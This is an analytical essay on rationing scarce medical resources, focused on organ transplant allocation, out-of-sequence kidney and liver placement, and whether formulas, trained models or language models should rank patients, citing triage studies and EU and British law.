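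In a second scheme, NHS Blood and Transplant is setting up 15 pilot centers where staff will pass oxygenated fluid through doubtful livers after removal and test them. If the pilots succeed, they could allow 200 more liver transplants a year, according to British Liver Trust's *New Pilot Assessment and Recovery Centres could save hundreds of lives* (2026). The two schemes' estimates probably overlap. In 2024/25 there were 1,403 deceased donors and 874 liver transplants from them, so adding the combined 350 would require a usable liver from about 87% of donors. But 200 more transplants would nearly close the gap of 234. Some shortage would remain, because hospitals would probably start listing patients whom they now turn away.

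American results suggest that the pump helps. For every 100 donors after circulatory death in 2024, surgeons transplanted 37 livers without it, 57 with it, and 76 with a version that also restores blood flow to the chest, according to OPTN/SRTR. Teams may choose healthier donors for the procedure, and the registry has to infer its use from the timing of the operation, so the true effect may be smaller.

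The procedure also raises the question of whether the donor is still dead. Doctors declare death because circulation has stopped, and the pump then restarts it in part of the body. Surgeons block blood flow to the brain, which critics see as ensuring a death that doctors had already declared. NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (November 2026) reported that the American transplant system had approved its first national policy on the procedure, and that critics thought it failed to address their ethical concerns. If the critics are right, an absolute constraint forbids the way surgeons obtain some of the extra organs.

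Public trust also affects supply. In 2025 federal investigators reported that staff in Kentucky had begun preparing to recover organs from patients who still showed signs of life. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some people took their names off donor lists because their confidence had been shaken. The number of deceased donors in the United States fell by 2.5% in 2025, the first fall in more than a decade, although liver transplants rose by nearly 8%.

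Changing the law on consent has added less than its supporters hoped. England has presumed since 2020 that adults agree to donate unless they opt out, but staff still consult the family, and NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reported that consent rates were still falling every year. The United States, where people have to opt in, has about 48 deceased donors per million people, compared with 21 in the United Kingdom. Many more Americans die young of overdoses and injuries, so the comparison is weak evidence about which law is better, but presuming consent is clearly not enough.

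Israel tried a stronger incentive by giving registered donors priority for transplants. Family consent to donation rose from 45% to 55% in the following years, according to a 2016 study by Avraham Stoler, Jacob Lavee and colleagues. The rule moves patients up the list for a reason other than need or prospects, but its defenders argue that it produces more organs for everyone.

### Seven years to fund a pump

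Britain could have had more livers for transplant earlier. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Framework and Guidance for New Centres to ANRP* (2026) recounts that in 2018 its staff and clinicians made a business case for using the pump nationally but did not secure long-term funding. They submitted a revised case to the four health departments in August 2021. The departments at first gave no formal response, and approved it in 2025.

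The supplies cost £2,560 per donor. Supplying all 793 donors after circulatory death in 2025/26 would cost about £2 million, or roughly £13,500 for each of the 150 extra transplants, excluding staff and training. At 150 transplants a year, a seven-year delay would have meant about 1,000 lost transplants. The real loss was probably smaller, because some hospitals were already using the pump and there were fewer such donors in the earlier years.

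### Beds and Ebola vaccine

Germany entered the COVID-19 pandemic with about 34 intensive care beds per 100,000 people and Italy with about 9, according to OECD figures. Lombardy, an Italian region of 10 million, would have had about 860 beds for all patients at the Italian rate and about 3,400 at the German rate. It had about 1,380 COVID-19 patients in intensive care at its peak in April 2020. Its hospitals improvised extra beds, and Italy's association of intensive care doctors warned that an age limit for admission might become necessary. German hospitals took in more than 200 patients from Italy, France and the Netherlands.

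But the spare beds had looked wasteful. In 2019 a study for the Bertelsmann Foundation argued that Germany would be better off with fewer than 600 hospitals instead of about 1,400. Idle beds and the nurses to staff them cost money every year, and in most years spending that money elsewhere would save more people.

The Ebola vaccine is a clearer case of a shortage that early spending could have prevented. Canadian scientists showed in 2005 that it protected monkeys, but human trials began only during the West African epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people from 2014 to 2016. In August 2014 Canada could offer the World Health Organization only about 800 to 1,000 experimental doses. In January 2016 Gavi, an international vaccine fund, committed $5 million so that the manufacturer would keep 300,000 doses ready. When Ebola broke out in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018,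 health workers vaccinated more than 300,000 people.

### Who may plead scarcity?

The duty to allocate well seems to be the same whatever caused the shortage. A surgeon who receives a liver tonight cannot undo a funding decision from 2018, and if she ignored the ranking in protest, more people might die. But this justifies only the surgeon, not the people who caused the shortage. Suppose a ship's captain sells half the lifeboats before a voyage and the ship sinks. He must still fill the remaining boats to save as many people as possible. A sailor can tell the people left on deck that there was no room, but that does not excuse the captain, because he sold the other boats.

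Even if the ranking is right, whoever caused the shortage may have wronged the people who are turned away. Those responsible would then owe them more than a fair place in the queue, starting with an explanation and an effort to end the shortage. Compensation is harder, because nobody can tell who would have lived. Of the 1,096 patients who joined the British liver list in 2022/23, about 120 (11%) died or became too ill for a transplant within two years. Another 150 livers a year would have gone to some of them, but no family could prove that their relative would have received one, so each could claim only for a lost chance.

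A preventable shortage is not always a wrong, either. If a health department declined to buy spare ventilators and used the money for vaccines that saved more lives, the patients it later refused suffered a loss but have no good complaint. The decision about the £2 million for pumps is harder to defend, though a department could do so by naming a better use for the money.

### Does a good ranking take the pressure off?

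A more radical objection is that smooth rationing prolongs a shortage by making it bearable. Calabresi and Bobbitt thought that societies like to say life is beyond price and are uncomfortable having to admit otherwise. In their view, societies therefore favor allocation methods that hide the choice, and switch methods when the current one's flaws become too obvious.

The history of dialysis gives this some support. The Seattle committee's choices were notorious, and within a decade Congress was paying for nearly everyone's treatment. American taxpayers now spend about $52 billion a year on kidney failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026). *The Painful Prescription* (Aaron and Schwartz, 1984) found that British doctors quietly turned away many older patients, often telling them that nothing useful could be done.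 Britain went on treating far fewer people, but it also had a fixed health budget, so publicity might not have had the same effect there.

If scores relieved the pressure in the same way, supply should have stagnated after their introduction. In the United States it did the opposite. Deceased donors rose from about 6,200 in 2002, when MELD began to rank liver patients, to about 8,000 in 2006, helped by a government campaign in hospitals. They then doubled between 2013 and 2024. In Britain, supply fell after the benefit score began in March 2018:

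| Year | Livers from donors after brain death (scored from 2018) | Livers from donors after circulatory death (not scored) | All liver transplants | Active list at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016/17 | 737 | 209 | 980 | 530 |
| 2017/18 | 813 | 200 | 1,043 | 359 |
| 2019/20 | 753 | 170 | 942 | 450 |
| 2021/22 | 629 | 194 | 848 | 644 |
| 2024/25 | 561 | 313 | 901 | 662 |

The fall came entirely from donors after brain death, whose livers the score allocates. There were fewer of these donors, but surgeons did not become choosier about their livers in the later years. They transplanted 629 livers from 785 such donors in 2021/22 (80%) and 561 from 676 in 2024/25 (83%). The score is also unlikely to have caused an earlier rise in unused livers. Mehew and colleagues found that, with other donor characteristics held equal, the odds of a liver going unused were 24% higher in the scheme's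 first two years than before, but they were 27% higher for livers outside the scheme. The researchers suspect that hospitals were offering more doubtful livers.

The health departments' slowness to fund the pump fits the objection better. They funded it only once the list had grown, although the same score was in use throughout. This suggests that politicians respond to the length of a queue, regardless of the rule that orders it.

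Allocation rules can affect supply more directly by making organs take longer to reach patients. In March 2021 the United States began offering kidneys across wider areas, and the share of recovered kidneys that went unused rose from 21.2% to 25.8%, according to SRTR, the national transplant registry. That difference amounts to about 2,360 of 50,849 kidneys. The donors were also somewhat older and more often died of circulatory failure, so the new rule can account for only part of the increase.

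Concealment is a better target for criticism than efficiency. Patients can learn from a published score that they are competing for too few organs, whereas an American kidney patient may never learn that a surgeon has refused an offer on their behalf. The National Kidney Foundation's *Giving People on the Kidney Transplant Waitlist a Voice in Organ Offers* argues that hospitals should tell them. Telling them would create pressure for change without making the ranking worse. Deliberately allocating organs badly to shame politicians into spending more would sacrifice today's patients to help later ones.

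### What an honest appeal to scarcity must show

Anyone who defends a ranking by citing a shortage should be able to show that no usable organ, bed or dose is going unused for reasons unrelated to patients' interests. American kidney programs cannot show this while some hospitals routinely refuse kidneys that others transplant successfully. Defenders should also be able to name the known ways of increasing supply and explain why nobody has adopted them. Cost is a good reason only if the money did comparable good elsewhere, and an ethical objection to a method of obtaining organs can also be a good reason. An underfunded shelter has to answer the same questions, including whether it has tried managed intake.

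Even if the test is failed, staff should keep ranking, since those already waiting still need someone to choose well. But the people who control supply cannot cite the ranking as proof that they did all they could. Scarcity also justifies a ranking only while it lasts. If British surgeons do gain 200 livers a year, a score built to choose who goes without will need a new justification for each patient it still delays.

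## Does it matter that a machine does the ranking?

Even when a shortage is real and a transplant network has agreed on how to rank the waiting patients, a person or machine still has to apply that ranking each time a donor dies. The Seattle committee made its decisions through discussion. A computer now does most of the ranking for organs, and researchers are testing systems that leave even less to people. The systems differ in how far a patient who is not chosen can check the result.

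| | Published formula | Trained model | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The MELD score for livers | A program that estimates how likely a kidney is to go unused | A chatbot that a nurse asks which of two patients to treat first |
| What produces the ranking | A short list of weights that anyone can read | Hundreds of decision trees that a program built from past records | Patterns in a huge body of text, together with the wording of the question |
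| Can the patient check it? | Yes, with a calculator | Only by running the model | Hardly, since a repeated question may get a different answer |

The British liver score falls between a formula and a trained model. NHS Blood and Transplant publishes the score's inputs, but few patients could calculate their own score.

### Skipping the list

In April 2024 a kidney donated in Texas matched Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old in Michigan who had waited nearly a decade. Matches were rare for him because his antibodies would attack almost any organ. He was at the top of the regular list, but an Illinois hospital had first claim on the kidney for a patient who needed more than one organ. When that operation fell through, the Texas procurement organization should have offered the kidney to Marcus. Instead it made the Illinois hospital an "open offer," which lets a hospital choose any of its own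 patients. The hospital chose a man in his 40s who was 3,557 places further down the list and had waited less than six months.

The kidney had been outside the donor's body for 10 hours, and kidneys can last up to 48 hours, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Marcus later got a kidney that suited him less well and still needed dialysis two days a week.

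Such cases had become common. GAO, which investigates for Congress, reports in *Systemic Issues Plague Life Saving Organ Transplant Program* that procurement organizations placed 19% of organs out of order in 2024. GAO counts 41,119 transplants from deceased donors that year, so about 7,800 were out of order. Over five years, more than 1,200 people died after procurement organizations had skipped them near the top of a list. Their surgeons were not asked about those organs, though they might have refused some.

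### Did skipping save organs?

The procurement organizations say they skip patients to avoid waste. The government judges them on how many organs they place, but hospitals often refuse organs of doubtful quality. Offering a kidney to a hospital that is likely to accept it may save one that would otherwise be thrown away. *Fixing a Mismatch*, an article on matching donors and recipients by age, defends the practice on these grounds, as long as organizations use it appropriately.

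Some evidence supports them. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* reports that hospitals had already declined a third of these kidneys at least 100 times. In *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026) trained a model on American donors from 2022 and 2023 to estimate the chance that a donor's kidneys would go unused. For donors outside the training data, the average estimate was 22% when hospitals accepted the kidneys in the proper order, 40% when at least one was allocated out of order, and 72% when none were used. Kidneys allocated out of order were therefore harder to place on average. Their true risk of going unused under a strict list may have been higher than 40%, because the model learned from records in which some kidneys were used only because they were allocated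 out of order.

Other evidence suggests that much of the skipping was unnecessary. A donor's two kidneys are usually of similar quality, so *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,313 donors with one kidney placed in order and the other out of order.

| | Kidney placed in order | Other kidney, placed out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Median place on the list | 9 | 462 |
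| Median hours in cold storage | 19.4 | 24.1 |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Recipients who had not yet needed dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, for the rest | 4.7 | 2.7 |

The second kidney spent longer on ice and typically went to someone who had waited less time, but the recipients' survival did not differ significantly. Organizations typically left the list for the second kidney at about the 393rd place in 2020 and at the 28th by 2024. In 2024, only 15% of these second kidneys went to the hospital that had just accepted the first.

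Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the last figure has an innocent explanation, since a hospital may not want two risky kidneys from one donor. The records also omit damage to a single kidney. Because every kidney in the study reached a patient, the comparison cannot show how many would have been lost without skipping, but it does show that the practice favored people who were already better off.

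National figures show a similar pattern. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* reports that 41% of the kidneys placed by skipping the list were in the better half for quality, and finds that skipping had no appreciable effect on how many kidneys hospitals used. Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024*, found that skipping rose from 5% to 18% for livers, but the organizations that skipped most did not get more organs from each donor. According to OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, the share of organs going unused rose along with skipping, but organizations were also recovering more organs from older and sicker donors, which weakens this evidence.

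### The return to the list

Federal lawyers advised OPTN that transplant hospitals, not procurement organizations, may use the exception for organs at risk of waste. In August 2025 the federal health department launched a public dashboard of out-of-order offers and transplants (HHS, 2025). HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) lists other measures from that year, including a compliance report on each of the 55 procurement organizations and a pause in work on new continuous scores.

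The overall rate had already fallen to 15.2% in June 2025, according to *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* (Becker's Hospital Review). By January 2026 it was reportedly less than half its peak.

If skipping had been saving many kidneys, the share that hospitals used should have dropped as skipping declined. He, Thomas and Reed (2026), in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, compared the year to October 2024 with the year after. Out-of-order kidney transplants fell from 20.2% to 16.8%, while the share of recovered kidneys that hospitals transplanted rose from 69.7% to 72.0%. Several rules changed at the same time, and organizations recovered about 1,200 fewer kidneys, so the comparison cannot prove that skipping was useless. Out-of-order transplants declined among better kidneys but stayed at about three in ten among the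 worst 15%, where the argument that skipping prevents waste is most plausible.

A faster ranking might serve kidneys at risk of going unused better than staff discretion. Ashlagi and Roth (2026), in *Out of Sequence Offers*, propose that the computer re-rank patients as new information about an organ arrives. Hospitals often refuse a kidney for several patients at once, which suggests that the kidney is the problem. One such refusal before recovery raises the chance that the kidney goes unused from 28% to 35%, and five raise it to 88%. Under this proposal, the next offer would follow a rule that everyone can read instead of going to a surgeon whom staff favor.

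OPTN's board discussed a similar plan in January 2026. Several hospitals would consider a hard-to-place kidney at the same time, and the highest-ranked patient among those who accepted would get it. According to OPTN's summary, every valid offer would be electronic and time-stamped, which would rule out offers made by unrecorded phone call. One danger is that refusals lead to more refusals. If a few cautious hospitals turn down a good kidney, the computer may mark it as doubtful and send it away from patients who would have done well with it.

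### Who answers for the result?

The skipping episode supports an argument that Segal, in *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?*, made about hospital care. Doctors owe each patient the best possible treatment, which makes them poor judges between patients, whereas a computer applies the same rule no matter who is pleading. Segal also thought that hospitals should wait until the technology had matured before using it.

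Critics reply that a computer cannot answer for what it does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. When a machine learns its behavior from data, its makers may be unable to foresee what it will do, and its users cannot control it, so neither seems fully to blame. The gap is small for a published formula. Thirty named members of OPTN's board voted for the lung weights of 2026, and patients knew whom to write to. The people who skipped patients were harder to hold to account, as the committee that reviewed such cases closed more than 99.5% of them without action.

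The objection is stronger against a trained model. If a hospital buys one from a company and a patient dies after a low ranking, the company can point out that the hospital chose to use it, the hospital can cite the company's test results, and the doctor can say that the screen showed a low number. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls the last person in such a chain a "moral crumple zone," someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A hospital can prevent this by naming in advance who approved the model, who monitors its errors and who can switch it off.

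A formula can also hide human wrongdoing. In 2012 investigators found that doctors at Göttingen in Germany had falsified patients' records to raise their liver scores, for example by reporting dialysis that never took place. The computer ranked the patients correctly according to the false figures. The number of deceased donors in Germany fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013, and many doctors blamed the scandal.

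### Arguing with a number

A patient who thinks a committee misjudged her can, in principle, ask it to reconsider, but Sarah Meredith could not do this with the British liver score. Patients also need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it, and a formula makes those reasons clearer than most committees do. Patients are rarely present when an American selection committee turns them down. Grace, the invented patient with a MELD score of 25, can see that bilirubin gave her 6.32 points, check the sum and demand a new blood test.

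Software can estimate which inputs raised or lowered a trained model's prediction. A patient might learn that her age lowered her expected survival by 90 days. She would not learn from this why another patient came first, because that also depends on the other patient's data, which privacy rules may keep from her. She also cannot tell whether the explanation describes how the model made its prediction or only approximates it.

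An opaque model may be more acceptable in some parts of transplantation than in others. A patient deciding whether to accept a doubtful kidney might reasonably choose the most accurate forecast available, even if nobody can explain it, because the risk is hers. But when a model ranks patients, giving an organ to one means denying it to another, who has not agreed to this and has a stronger claim to an explanation.

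### One error, everywhere

A misjudgment in a national score can harm patients across the country, as it did young British liver patients, while one surgeon's misjudgment harms only that surgeon's patients. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision becomes much worse when the same system makes it everywhere, because the people it excludes have nowhere else to go.

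Suppose three hospitals each wrongly refuse 20% of suitable patients, and a patient can apply to all of them. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three refuse her is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all use the same model, the chance is 20%. The hospitals are no less accurate on average, but the harm now falls on the same patients at all three.

An organ that one patient wrongly loses goes to another, so a shared error shifts deaths between patients more than it adds to them. A shared error is also easier to find and correct. OPTN corrected the lung score's treatment of blood type O within months, and restored waiting time to more than 14,000 Black kidney candidates. When the lung weights changed in May 2026, HRSA reported that every candidate's score had been updated and existing exceptions adjusted in proportion. Patients whom procurement organizations skipped can't get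 a comparable correction because, according to former workers who spoke to the New York Times, some open offers were never entered in the computer or were entered with a false reason.

### The broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described a kind of case in which people should overrule a formula, such as when it predicts that a professor will go to the movies tonight but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. But people too often see such exceptions where there are none. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared formulas with expert judgment about health and behavior. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of studies, even though they often had more information.

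American liver allocation allows exceptions without letting anyone skip the list. If a hospital thinks a patient's MELD score understates the danger, it can ask the National Liver Review Board for a higher one. A computer picks five reviewers at random from around the country, and the patient gets the higher score if enough of them agree. For common conditions, such as small liver cancers that meet set criteria, approval is automatic. The patient is then ranked under the same rules as everyone else, and the request stays on record.

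The board replaced eleven regional boards in 2019, partly because similar patients had a better chance of an exception in some regions than in others. The national board still relies on what doctors write, so patients have an advantage if their hospital is practiced at drafting requests. Each patient who moves up the list also moves someone else down, and no one in the discussion speaks for that other patient.

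### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Many people would accept a machine's ranking if a human made the final decision. Experiments suggest that the human often repeats the machine's recommendation. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
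|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

At these rates, if a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, the most experienced reviewers would keep 74 of its correct answers and fix about 5 of its 10 errors, leaving 79 correct answers instead of 90. Reviewers can therefore reduce accuracy by changing good answers even while they catch some bad ones.

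Explanations do not solve the problem. Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians short case histories of patients with breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians got 73% of diagnoses right. A good model raised this by about 3 percentage points. A biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in everyone over 80, lowered it by 11 points. When the biased model displayed the part of the X-ray it had relied on, accuracy was 9 points lower than without help, and most clinicians did not notice the bias.

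Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to beat that benchmark when the person was better than the machine, and to fall short of it when the machine was better. Asking a doctor to check a model that is usually better than the doctor may therefore reassure the public without helping patients.

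These experiments concern diagnosis, where a reviewer has one patient and can look for signs that the machine missed. Reviewing a ranking is harder, because a surgeon who checks the patient at the top of the list may find no reason to reject her and never see the patient who should have been ranked above her. Having two reviewers, as Germany's void triage statute required, is no safeguard if both have already read the same score. Reviewing whole groups may be more useful, since the fault in Stanford's vaccine formula was visible only in the list as a whole.

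### Models in the emergency room

Emergency departments are further along than transplant networks in using trained models for triage. At three American emergency departments, Andrew Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied a tool that estimates each new patient's risk and suggests a priority level, which the nurse may change. They compared more than 170,000 visits from before and after its introduction. After its introduction, nurses were better at identifying patients who would need critical care, emergency surgery or admission, and patients moved through the department faster. The departments did not introduce the tool at random, so other changes may have contributed.

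General language models have had more mixed results. Christopher Williams and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the notes of 10,000 pairs of emergency patients and asked which patient in each pair was more urgent. Its choice matched the hospital's triage levels 89% of the time. On a smaller sample, it did about as well as a doctor.

A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how soon to seek care. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions, for 960 answers. In 52% of true emergencies, it recommended care that was not urgent enough. It recognized textbook emergencies such as strokes but told some patients with failing lungs to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent if a relative played down the symptoms. The patient's race and sex made no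 significant difference, though the study was too small to rule one out. Newer models may well do better, but a hospital would have to run the test again to know, because companies replace these systems every few months.

A much larger test did find differences between groups. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real, and changed only the description of the patient, using 31 social labels and a version with none. Across more than 1.7 million answers, the models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich, and urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or gay. For some gay and transgender patients, they recommended mental health assessments six or seven times as often as the doctors thought necessary.

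Some of these errors would move a patient up a triage list, so the models did not only disadvantage marginalized patients. But patients with identical symptoms should get the same priority, and many real medical notes include labels such as "homeless." A formula has no input for such a label, while a hospital using a language model would have to remove it from the notes, and other details might still reveal it.

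Language models also bring moral preferences that nobody has voted on. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, John Dickerson, Hadi Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked several models to choose between pairs of imaginary kidney patients and compared the answers with those of human volunteers. The models weighted the patients' characteristics quite differently than people did. People often said they were undecided between similar patients, while the models nearly always picked one, even when offered a coin toss. A little further training on human answers brought the models closer to people in both respects.

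That makes the problem look solvable, but someone still has to decide whose answers to use, a question OPTN faced openly when it surveyed people about the lung score. The resulting weight would appear in a table if the ranking used a formula, but in a language model it would be spread across billions of numbers, and rewording the question might change it.

### What the public accepts

Max Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, who also ran the survey on predicting patients' behavior, report in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (2023) that 69.2% of 172 British adults found it acceptable for AI to help allocate livers. Respondents expected AI to be more consistent and less biased than people, but worried that it would dehumanize health care and miss important nuances. They rated accuracy, impartiality and consistency as more important in a decision-maker than empathy or the ability to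 explain its decisions.

In the same survey, 72.7% of respondents said they would be no less likely to donate their organs if AI allocated them, while the rest might be less willing or were unsure. Survey answers are a poor guide to what families decide at a bedside, but even a small drop in donation would matter. If one American donor in a hundred withdrew, patients would lose about 400 transplants a year, which could cancel out the gain from a better model. The sample was small and came from an online panel, whose members are probably more comfortable with computers than most patients.

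Transplant recipients seem more cautious. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, the position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), reports that British studies have found them open to AI but wary of its unsupervised use in high-stakes decisions. The society wants AI to support clinicians' expertise, not replace it. It warns that doctors may trust a computer over their own better judgment, especially when inexperienced or short of time, and may lose skills they no longer use. It suggests regular practice with the AI switched off. It also cites evidence that an AI's explanations can make doctors more confident in a wrong answer. It asks developers to report how a model performs in each group of patients.

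The society's principle is easier to apply to accepting an organ than to ranking patients. Surgeons judge whether a liver suits a particular patient, and a model can support that judgment. But no clinician ranks the national list using expertise that a computer might replace, and the American experience shows what can happen when people set the computer's order aside. Kourounis and colleagues describe the paper as a starting point and list bias in organ allocation among the problems that still need specific guidance.

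### European and British law

The European Union's AI Act classes systems for "emergency healthcare patient triage" as high-risk. Their makers must test them for foreseeable harms, use suitable data, keep logs, and design them so that a person can understand, override or stop them. The Act also requires that the people in charge know about the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Patients seriously affected by such a system can ask the hospital for a clear explanation of its role.

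The EU AI Act does not list organ allocation by name, but Kourounis and colleagues expect most transplant AI to count as high-risk because it is medical device software. Under the original timetable, the Act's duties for high-risk systems would have applied to emergency triage from August 2, 2026 and to medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2, 2027 for triage systems and August 2, 2028 for devices.

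The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their results, but not rules written entirely by people. It therefore probably does not cover a fixed table of points, even one that decides who lives. The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, does not exclude human-written rules. It generally forbids decisions with serious effects on a person if they rest solely on automated processing. Where an exception allows such a decision, the person must have safeguards, usually including the right to human review and to challenge the result. For health data, the exceptions are narrower and require the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

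Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have broadened these rights. In 2023 it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so a company cannot avoid the rule just by having an employee formally make the final decision. In February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman refused a phone contract, it held that people are entitled to a clear explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

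Britain relaxed its version of the rule in February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organizations may now make more decisions by machine alone if they tell people, let them object and provide a human review on request. The stricter limits still apply to decisions that use health data. A decision counts as solely automated if no person had a "meaningful" part in it.

It is unclear how that test applies to a waiting list. When the British computer offers a liver to the patient at the top, a surgeon and the patient decide whether to accept it, which is surely meaningful involvement. But nobody considers the patient in tenth place, for whom the ranking was just as decisive.
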